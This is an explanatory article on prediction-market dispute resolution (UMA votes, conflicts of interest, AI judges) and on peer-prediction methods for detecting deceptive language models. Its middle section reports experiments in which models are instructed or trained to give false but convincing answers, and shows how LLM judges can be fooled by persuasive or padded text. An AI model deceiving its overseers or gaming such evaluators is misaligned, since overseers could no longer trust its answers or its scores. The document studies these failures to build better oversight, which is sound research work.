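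An earlier analysis by DL News found that prominent members of an online trading group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and had rarely lost money on them. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied wrongdoing and said that group members often disagreed about outcomes. The results are consistent with the group influencing votes, but also with its members being better than others at reading rules and predicting how people would vote.

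UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and defended this by telling the *Journal* that the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Scout was bluntly describing the problem of finding a judge who is both able and trusted. There is some truth in the claim, since reading a long contract and checking the news takes work, and people with money at stake have the best reason to do it. The platform could also pay disinterested people to do that work, but UMA's flat penalties give them little reason to.

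UMA argues that false verdicts would destroy the value of the voters' own tokens, but this may not deter a voter with few tokens and a large bet. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. Nic Carter, a founding partner of the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks Polymarket should take responsibility for the decisions itself. Chepkova notes that Polymarket had a legal reason to use outside voters, because they strengthened its argument that it was a decentralized offshore system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator.

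### Reforms since August 2025

The first major reform limited who can propose answers. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (August 2025) reported that token holders had approved the change and that the initial whitelist of proposers had 37 addresses. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, the list included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, as well as users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Some critics objected that this gave a small council too much control. Others argued that clearer rules would prevent more disputes than better proposers would.

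UMA reported a steep fall in disputes in the first month, but monthly rulings then nearly tripled between the autumn and April. Growth in trading probably accounts for some of this increase. The reform targeted careless and premature proposals. It did not clarify the meaning of "permanent" or "suit", or change the voters or their conflicts of interest.

Later changes have given UMA more administrative control. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a new UMA-owned contract that connects the second version of Polymarket's markets to the oracle and lets UMA control how requests are created and repeated. UMA's managed oracle also lets administrators adjust the bond and objection period for individual requests and restrict who can finalize an answer. These powers could help prevent mistakes, but users have to trust whoever holds them.

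Polymarket may eventually replace UMA. It has confirmed plans for its own token, POLY, but has announced no launch date. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* predicts that POLY will play a role in disputes. A new token would not by itself prevent large holders from dominating a vote or voters from betting on the answer. Polymarket and UMA have also been researching a new oracle with EigenLayer, a blockchain project.

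Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough change in the design mentioned earlier, which pays voters according to a dispute's difficulty and accepts a question for voting only if enough stake backs it. In a simulation based on past disputes, 99% of the accepted markets needed rewards of at most about $120 under the main assumptions, and less than $500 when checking was expensive. Paying people to check evidence therefore looks affordable for most disputes of this kind.

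Other platforms avoid token votes. Kalshi, Polymarket's main US rival, has its own staff settle disputes under rules filed with the regulator, so its users must trust the company. In May 2026, Hyperliquid, a blockchain trading platform, introduced contracts that settle automatically from a data source named in advance. Software on the computers that maintain its blockchain reads the source, and there is no backup vote.

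Automatic settlement removes the voters, but people can still manipulate the data. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts that settled on bitcoin's price at the end. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, seconds before settlement. They estimate that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months, an average of $80 per contract. A contract could settle on the correct price and still pay someone who had just moved it. An AI benchmark with an automatic test has a similar weakness if the system being graded can influence what the test measures.

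In early December 2026, Polymarket was still putting disputed questions through two rounds of proposals and a final review. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a contract on whether bitcoin would move out of wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous creator, by the end of the year. Two people had proposed "yes", and both proposals were challenged. Nobody knows for certain which wallets are Nakamoto's, so the rules rely on labels from Arkham, a blockchain data company. A transaction doesn't count if Arkham removes the label or attributes the wallet to someone else. Using these labels makes the question easier to settle, but the answer then depends partly on what one company publishes.

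### Why the error rate is unknown

None of these records show how often UMA gets the answer wrong. Calculating an error rate requires comparing its verdicts with the right answers, but the disputes went to a vote because people disagreed about what the right answers were.

Even the accuracy scores used to choose proposers have this problem. The obvious way to compute them is to count how often a person's proposals matched the final outcome. That would treat whoever proposed "yes" on the minerals deal as accurate and the person who objected as wrong. A high score shows that someone is good at predicting what UMA will accept, whether or not UMA is right.

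Verdicts that overturn a proposal don't provide an error rate either, because they show that the proposer and the voters disagreed but not which of them was mistaken. A false proposal that nobody disputes within two hours is accepted and looks the same as a correct one in the data. The 99% of proposals that nobody disputed may well be almost all correct, but the lack of a dispute doesn't prove it.

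Independent experts could measure the error rate directly by deciding a random sample of old questions without seeing the verdicts. This should work well for sports results and prices, but it would be harder for the disputes that matter most. Suppose a panel reviews 200 contested verdicts, agrees that 150 were right and 10 were wrong, and can't agree about the other 40. The error rate is then between 5% and 25%, depending on how one counts the 40. The panel would also need the exact rules that applied at the time, including any clarifications. Nechepurenko could match only 56% of the questions on the blockchain with Polymarket's published descriptions of them.

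Concentration is much easier to measure, because token balances and votes are public. Conflicts of interest are harder to measure, but investigators can establish a minimum by tracing wallets. Both are reasons to distrust a verdict, but neither shows that it was false. The seven largest voters on Iran may have been right, and a thousand small, disinterested voters could have made the same mistake about the minerals deal.

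The lawsuit over Strategy's bitcoin could lead to an outside judgement on one of these disputes, but the court might decide the case on Polymarket's terms of use without ruling on whether the sale counted.

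## Does peer prediction tell honest language models from deceptive ones?

Experiments with language models can supply the error rates missing from the oracle records. Researchers can score models on questions with known answers, keeping the answer key hidden until they check the scores against it. Qiu and colleagues did this for peer prediction in a study they presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. They wanted to know whether a weak model that can't solve a problem can still help identify which of several stronger models is answering honestly.

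### From a puzzle to a score

Qiu and colleagues begin a talk on the method by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds one rotation to the obvious answer of three, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who believes it is three won't expect anyone to say four. So a person who can't do the mathematics could ask people to predict each other's answers and trust whoever predicts best.

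This fails if people lie. For example, a reward for predicting others while being hard to predict would encourage people to answer at random. The final method therefore asks the participating models only for answers, and a separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions. The expert may be much weaker than the participants. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer is being scored, and another is the target.

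The expert first receives three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave. It then receives the new question, and the program measures the probability that the expert assigns to the target's exact text, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The models take turns in both roles, and each model's score combines what it earned as a source. Their answers include their reasoning and are typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

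To see how the scores work, suppose that "three" and "four" are the only possible answers to the puzzle. The expert gives a 20% chance that any participant will say "four". This rises to 60% if the source has said "four" and falls to 10% if the source has said "three". With natural logarithms, the source earns:

| | Target says "four" | Target says "three" |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "four" | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 | ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 |
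| Source says "three" | ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 | ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 |

If two honest models say "four" and one deceptive model says "three", each honest model scores 0.41 in total and the deceptive one scores −1.39. With two honest and two deceptive models, the honest ones still score higher, at −0.29 against −1.27, because a match on an unusual answer again adds more to the score. If the truth were the expected answer and the lie the unexpected one, the deceptive models would score higher in that tie. Two deceptive models also outscore a single honest one, at −0.58 against −1.39.

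If there are only two participants and they disagree, both earn −0.69. Their scores are equal under any expert whose probabilities are consistent with each other, because each answer is then equally informative about the other. The score therefore doesn't reflect the asymmetry in the puzzle, where the better-informed person can predict the other but not the reverse. Except in any rounds that pair a model with itself, a real expert can score one of two participants higher only if its predictions are inconsistent.

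### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. The person running the method doesn't need to know the prior.

The theorem compares a model's score for being honest with the score the same model would have got by lying. It doesn't guarantee that an honest model will outscore a deceptive one in the same group, which an evaluator needs in order to rank them. In the example with two participants, a model whose peer says "four" scores 1.10 by agreeing and −0.69 by saying "three", so it does better by being honest. But if one of them lies, both get the same score.

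Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior the biggest barrier to practical use, since models may learn from different data. Their second theorem replaces it with a large and varied pool. The participants and experts can have different priors as long as these come from the same population and don't differ too wildly. With enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to suit one reader's beliefs stops paying when there are many different readers. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

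(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, L limits how far the priors differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most a model can expect to gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 5% and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller pools may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover the main training experiment, which used a group of four participants with one expert.

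Neither theorem covers collusion. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues also say that a model has no reason to report something only it knows, because this wouldn't help to predict anyone else's answer. That would be a serious loss if the purpose is to learn from a system that knows more than its overseers. They suggest a large, varied group as a remedy for both problems, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

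### Retraining a deceptive model

For their experiments, Qiu and colleagues combined existing benchmarks into a set of 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The team first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth of the size. The team then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring ones.

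This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on scores from LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model directly scores the answers of another, worked less well, whether the judge was the same tiny model or one with 7 billion parameters.

It's impressive that such a weak model could provide a useful training signal, but three of the four copies were honest, and a single deceptive model among honest ones is easy to penalize, as in the puzzle example. The training also restored abilities that the model had before the team damaged it. When the team applied peer prediction to an undamaged Llama, its accuracy hardly changed.

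### Why a weaker expert can do better

Another set of experiments measured how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Each group of participants consisted of copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and some were told to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts and judges ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The team fitted a statistical model that predicts from a score whether an answer was honest, and measured its prediction error.

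LLM-as-a-judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. A judge that can't find the error in an answer can judge it by little except how convincing it sounds, which the deceptive models were trying to maximize. Peer prediction, by contrast, separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

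Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, which helps a lot if it is honest and does a lot of damage if it is false. For example, if an honest source raises the probability a strong expert gives the target's answer from 90% to 95%, the source earns ln(0.95/0.9), or about 0.05. Raising a weak expert's probability from 20% to 60% would earn it ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10.

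The expert might only be measuring similarity, with honest models winning because most of the group is honest. The team therefore tested honest and deceptive versions of models from three different families, and the pattern held. It also held for MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead when other researchers trained it on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. These tests make the result more credible, but they don't fully rule out similarity as the explanation, because honest answers to a question with one right answer tend to agree whichever model writes them, while deceptive models may each choose a different falsehood. If the lies matched too, the method would have more trouble telling honest models from deceptive ones.

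Adding participants improved detection. Groups of experts also tended to do better than their best single member, as long as the smaller experts had more weight. Peer prediction takes more computing time than a judge. One run over the whole dataset with two 8B participants and a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 GPU-hours, while a 7B judge takes 10 to 30 GPU-hours to grade one 8B model.

### When the scores mislead

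An overseer usually cares whether an answer is correct, as well as whether the model that gave it was trying to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores correlated with correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
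|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations between score and correctness to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. This does reduce correlations, but it cannot make a positive one negative. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

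On these figures, a trustworthy 7B model is better used directly as a judge. Peer prediction helps when only much weaker models are available, and then the choice of expert matters a lot. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the overseer still needs some ground truth.

A further test used two participants, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. Across six experts and six participant models, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker experts were not consistently better. Averaged over the participant models, the 7B Qwen expert did best, at 74%, compared with 58% for the 3B Qwen expert and 73% for the 0.5B one. With two participants, any difference in scores depends on inconsistencies in the expert's predictions, which may explain the uneven results.

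A method that scores the honest model above the deceptive one on 80% of questions is more reliable for identifying the deceptive model than for settling a single contested question. If results on different questions are independent, the honest model will score higher on most of 11 questions about 99% of the time. On any one question, the method will still favor the deceptive answer one time in five.

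The results also vary by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' priors differ less in technical subjects. Because these are correlations between averages, even a high one doesn't show that the method can identify the right answer to a particular question.

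The method may therefore be weakest where people most need it, because humanities questions are often contested, while mathematics questions usually have an answer that someone can check. General knowledge fits this explanation less well, since its questions often have plain factual answers. A correct fact may help the expert less than a correct chain of reasoning does.

The last test varied how many of four Llama-3.1-8B participants were deceptive. With a 7B expert, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 360M expert, honest models scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. With the smaller expert, a model also scored higher on the whole by being honest than by switching to deception, whatever the other participants did. That is encouraging for training, but an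 evaluator who doesn't know how many participants are deceptive can't be sure that a high score indicates honesty.

### Paying judges for informative agreement

Chen and colleagues' method, Peer Elicitation Games, uses peer prediction to improve answers rather than to detect deceptive models. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges receive the determinant-based reward described earlier. Over 10 rounds on batches of eight questions, the method adjusts how likely each judge is to call an answer correct, without retraining the models. The judges' majority vote then decides which answer to accept.

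The method answered 87% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly, compared with 78% for the best alternative, which also used majority voting. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 71% against 60%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 23% against 18%, but guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. The method seems to help models combine what they already know, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

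The main experiments included no deceptive model. The proof also assumes that the judges err independently. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but judges that run separately can still make the same mistakes. Two of the three judges are built on Qwen models, and one of these is the model that writes the answers. The judges' individual accuracy on MMLU ranged from 42% to 63% at the start and from 68% to 69% at the end. They may have learned from each other, but an overseer can't treat their final votes as three independent opinions.

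*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to train models without an answer key. Three small models answer a mathematics question in turn, and the last one sees the others' answers before giving its own. The method measures how well each earlier answer predicts the final one and uses this to set how strongly each model is trained. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The reason isn't obvious, because each model trains on its own answer, and trains hardest on answers that predict the final one poorly. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training doesn't explain the gains. They didn't test deceptive models or subjects other than mathematics.

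### Scoring text by what it reveals about other text

Much of what AI systems produce, such as a summary or a review of a research paper, can't be marked simply right or wrong. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended peer prediction to such text by using a language model to predict one reviewer's report from another's.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an evaluation metric called GEM. It measures how much a review raises the probability that a language model assigns to another person's review of the same paper. A second model first rewrites both reviews to remove differences in style. A variant also gives the predicting model the paper's abstract, so that repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

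The team tested GEM on about 180 student reviews of project proposals, which an instructor had graded. The variant's scores correlated at 0.48 with the instructor's grades, slightly below the 0.54 of OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as a judge. But GPT-4o was easier to fool. On reviews of papers submitted to a conference, it gave higher scores when the team added meaningless sentences or had a language model rephrase the text, while GEM's scores did not significantly rise. When another model wrote reviews after seeing only the abstract, GPT-4o scored them about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the originals, whereas the GEM variant scored them about 0.6 lower.

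GEM still needs some human-written reviews for comparison. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the metric might rank GPT-4o as the best reviewer, because its reviews would best predict the others.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposes a simpler test, called TVD-MI. It asks a language model whether two responses are about the same item. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognizes plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus one. If the model recognizes 80% of the matching pairs and rejects 70% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.5. Guessing gives a score of zero on average.

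*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of these methods. It covers reviews, summaries and answers to questions in seven datasets, four of which have the human ratings needed for the correlations below. In 37 tests, the team made responses less informative, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked that the scores fell. In another 30, they changed the wording or tone without adding information and checked that the scores didn't rise. They also designed a new metric, which splits the reference text into separate statements and uses a model to judge whether the response supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated text, so that generic remarks add nothing to the score.

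| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Failures to penalize lost information (of 37) | Rewards for empty changes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to fool as a judge but not when the team used it inside the new metric, so the choice of model doesn't explain the weakness. A score that people would agree with on ordinary text can therefore be a poor reward for training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

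Two features of the test limit what the perfect results in the last column show. The team used a fixed list of changes, and they note that a model trained against a metric might find others. In five of the seven datasets, the reference text was a trusted answer instead of a peer's response, so most of the comparison assumes ground truth that isn't available for contested questions.

### Patterns that stand out more than truth

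All these methods look for patterns that different answers share, and the truth is only one possible pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much trouble this can cause for related methods for getting true answers from a model without labels, or with labels only for easier questions. The paper does not test Qiu and colleagues' method, but one approach it discusses also looks for labels that predict each other.

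One experiment gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature, such as a character who agrees with one of the solutions. Performance fell most when the feature was especially noticeable. In another experiment, each statement had one label for whether it was true and an unrelated one for its political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. A third experiment mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. Ideally, the methods would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but none did this reliably, which is a bad sign for using them on questions that may have no right answer.

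An overseer who knows what the misleading pattern is can partly correct for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study online workers who are supposed to label data themselves, for example by marking comments as toxic, but secretly ask a chatbot. Workers who copy the same chatbot agree with each other, so ordinary peer prediction can reward them.

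The person who commissioned the work can also collect labels from a chatbot, group the questions by those labels, and apply the earlier cross-question rule within each group. Workers who copied the chatbot exactly would say "toxic" for every comment in the group it called toxic. They would agree as often across questions as on the same question, so they would earn nothing. Grouping the questions by response length would likewise remove the reward for judging by length in the earlier example.

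To test this, the team replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often an honest worker outscored a cheater. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the honest worker scored higher 85% of the time under the new method, compared with 70% under the best older methods. The improvement was only one or two percentage points on the other three labeling tasks. The new method was also more dependable when the mix of cheaters was unfavorable. In the worst tenth of the trials on the preference data, the older methods fell below 50%, meaning they usually rated cheaters above honest workers.

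The strongest guarantee in the paper requires the commissioner's chatbot labels to account for everything the cheaters' labels have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally failed, even when all the labels came from separate runs of the same model. A weaker guarantee held when the commissioner used the same model as the cheaters, but it covers only workers who copy or guess on some questions, not those who blend the chatbot's answers with their own judgement. An overseer could group questions by length or by a known chatbot's answers, but not by a shared mistake that nobody has noticed.

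## Can language models settle disputed questions in place of voters?

Token holders take days to vote, and some of them have money on the answer. Some people who work on prediction markets would rather have a language model decide. The political economist Andrew Hall describes this idea in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Whoever creates a contract names an exact version of a model, the instructions it will receive and the sources it may read. The blockchain records these choices before anyone bets. When the contract ends, the model reads the evidence, and its answer determines who gets paid.

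Replacing voters with a language model removes several weaknesses of voting. Attackers can't sway the result by buying voting tokens, and the model has no bets of its own. Traders can read the model's instructions in advance. Anyone can check the verdict if the same model can be run again on the same evidence. One experimental system cost about half a cent per question.

Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses in the prices they pay. Predictability may be enough for a fair bet, but not for an answer key, because a judge that is predictably wrong about some type of question still gives the wrong grades to the systems it evaluates.

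An attacker can also target the sources instead of the voters. Hall mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, by Gensyn, a company that runs an AI-settled betting platform, describes a Paris temperature market that relied on a single airport sensor. In April 2026, the sensor's readings differed from every other weather source in the city, and one trader won over $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether someone heated the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. Planting a false story in several major newspapers would be much harder, but if the model and its instructions are public, an attacker can test drafts of the story on the model until one changes the verdict.

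Even an honest source can give the wrong answer. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end relied on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update the site until the 13th, so people who had bet on the 12th lost. A model that followed the contract's rules would have reached the same result. Sometimes there is no adequate source. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* gives the example of a contract on the destruction of Iran's Fordow nuclear facility, where the countries involved reported different outcomes and no neutral party had access.

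### A first verdict that voters can overturn

Gensyn's proposal keeps the voters but makes them harder to corrupt. A model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it only with a large majority. Let ε be the probability that the model is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share α to replace its answer with a false one. If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes a share of 1 − α. Gensyn weights the ease of each attack by how often the opportunity arises and defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of the two:

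max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

The vulnerability is smallest when the threshold α equals 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate. For a model that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%, which gives a vulnerability of 0.0475. If an attacker could influence the first answer, the lowest achievable vulnerability would be 0.5. These figures also reflect how many votes an attacker needs, so they aren't probabilities of a successful attack.

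The high threshold makes the model's errors hard to correct. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can keep a wrong answer in place, and the largest voter in UMA's dispute over peace with Iran held 16.7%. The calculation also assumes that all the other voters know the truth and vote for it. On a hard or ambiguous question, honest voters who judged independently would rarely reach 95% agreement, so the model's first answer would nearly always stand.

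The error rate in the formula should also be the rate on disputed questions. If a model errs on 5% of all questions but 30% of disputed ones, the best threshold for a dispute is 70%. Gensyn acknowledges that language models err in patterns, such as siding with whichever account sounds more confident, and that people could learn to exploit them. It suggests auditing models on old questions and adjusting the threshold to a model's stated confidence, if that confidence is accurate.

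### Agreement with UMA's results

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that had at least one dispute and later settled. They told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model every question three times and used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
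|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Wen and colleagues treated UMA's result as the ground truth without checking it independently, so these figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. Suppose every question had two possible answers and UMA was right on 90% of them. A model that agreed with UMA on 90% of the questions could then be right on 80% to 100% of them. It would be right on all of them if it differed from UMA only where UMA was wrong, and on 80% if it differed only where UMA was right.

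DeepSeek's answer differed from UMA's on 27 markets. These cases would be the most informative, but Wen and colleagues don't list them or examine which answer was right.

Some of the agreement was probably easy to reach, because many disputes are about premature proposals and the right answer is obvious later. Some of the 259 markets may also have settled on a second proposal, without a vote. Only the instructions kept the models from reading later news, so a model could have come across the verdict. Wen and colleagues don't report how many markets settled as "no", so we can't tell how well a program that always answered "no" would have done.

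Wen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict from a contract's rules whether people will dispute it. On equal numbers of disputed and undisputed contracts, the best model was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting news reports, and not from poor wording. But the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity. Wording can also look clear until something unexpected happens, as "permanent" did before there was an interim peace agreement.

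An earlier test, reported in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), used 1,660 outcomes from heavily traded Polymarket markets, whether or not anyone had disputed them. A system based on GPT-4o matched 89% of the outcomes overall, with 99.7% in sports and 84% in politics. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o agreed with only 78% of the results on disputed markets. The two systems searched for evidence differently, which may explain part of the gap, but disputed questions are probably also harder. Vass and colleagues also found that phrasing mattered a lot, and that adding explicit dates to the questions improved accuracy.

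Today's models are much stronger than any of these and would probably make fewer mistakes with dates and evidence. A higher rate of agreement would still not show whether UMA's voters were right about Zelenskyy's suit.

### One model or several

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models do better than one, using 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, whose staff check outcomes against sources named in advance. Kalshi's answers are still one company's decisions, but they make a better answer key than UMA's results on disputed markets because the questions were not selected for being disputed.

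The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Nano (some of the thesis's tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano). For each question, they all received the same web sources, up to ten. In one design, they answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
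| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions, which could be chance. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. For example, one question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 before January 2026. It did, but all three models answered "no" because the search had returned only old forecasts and they found no report of the index passing that level.

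The thesis's figures don't support Kota's explanation for the poor result after debate, which is that confident but mistaken models talked others out of correct answers. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, yet the debate design got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote. Most of the gap existed before the debate began. When the models' first answers all agreed, they were right 80% of the time in the debate design and 88% in the majority-vote design. Kota used separate prompts for the debate, so the wording of the instructions may have caused the difference. The experiment does show that changing answers during the debate didn't improve accuracy overall.

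Kota's more useful finding is about which questions to pass to people. The table breaks down the accuracy of the simple majority vote by whether the models agreed and by their average stated confidence.

| | Confidence above 0.91 | Confidence below 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% of 563 questions | 75.4% of 415 questions |
| Two against one | 56.5% of 46 questions | 58.2% of 165 questions |

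If the models settled only the 563 questions on which they agreed with high confidence, they would make 12 errors. People would have to decide the other 626, more than half of the total, but this would be a good use of their time because those questions contain 191 of the majority vote's 203 errors. The confidence cutoff of 0.91 is the median for these same questions, so it might not work as well on new ones.

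When the models disagreed, their confidence barely predicted their accuracy. This is a problem for Gensyn's idea of adjusting the voting threshold to a model's confidence, because the questions that models disagree on may well be the ones that people dispute.

### Systems in use

UMA has tried to automate proposals but not votes. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that its first bot was right only about 60% of the time. A later one, the Optimistic Truth Bot, was right about 78% of the time overall, or about 95% without early or ambiguous cases. Those figures imply that the excluded cases make up at least 18% of the total, including the ambiguous questions on which people most need help. In mid-2025, the bot only published recommendations, and UMA's stated goal was a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide".

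The bot's answers also depend on traders. It rejects an answer if Polymarket's prices imply at least 85% confidence in the opposite one (UMA, 2025). This helps catch faulty data, but it also lets traders block a correct answer by pushing the price far enough.

Gensyn's platform, Delphi, goes further and uses AI models to settle every market. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* names Gensyn's backer as a16z crypto, which also published Hall's case for AI judges. In the test version of Delphi, a market's creator chooses the model that will judge it, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. Cloud models such as GPT-5.3 can search the web, but rerunning them may not give an identical result. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges can fix prediction markets only if their decisions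 are reproducible.

Delphi's other option is a model that runs locally and produces a receipt, which anyone can use to repeat the computation. These models have no internet access, so the creator must look up the data and put it in the prompt. Suppose a contract depends on whether oil will exceed $120, and the true price is $107. If the creator enters $127, the model will answer "yes", and the receipt will show only that the model processed the false price correctly.

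When a market uses a cloud model, Gensyn's *Settling a Market* instructs the creator to run the prompt, paste in the response and select the outcome. The creator earns 1.5% of the trading volume and, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, also keeps a position in the market. That gives some creators a reason to cheat. If a model answers "yes" in one run out of ten, a creator who wants that answer has an 88% chance of getting it at least once in 20 runs. The settlement instructions include no appeal, although Gensyn's theoretical design relies on one.

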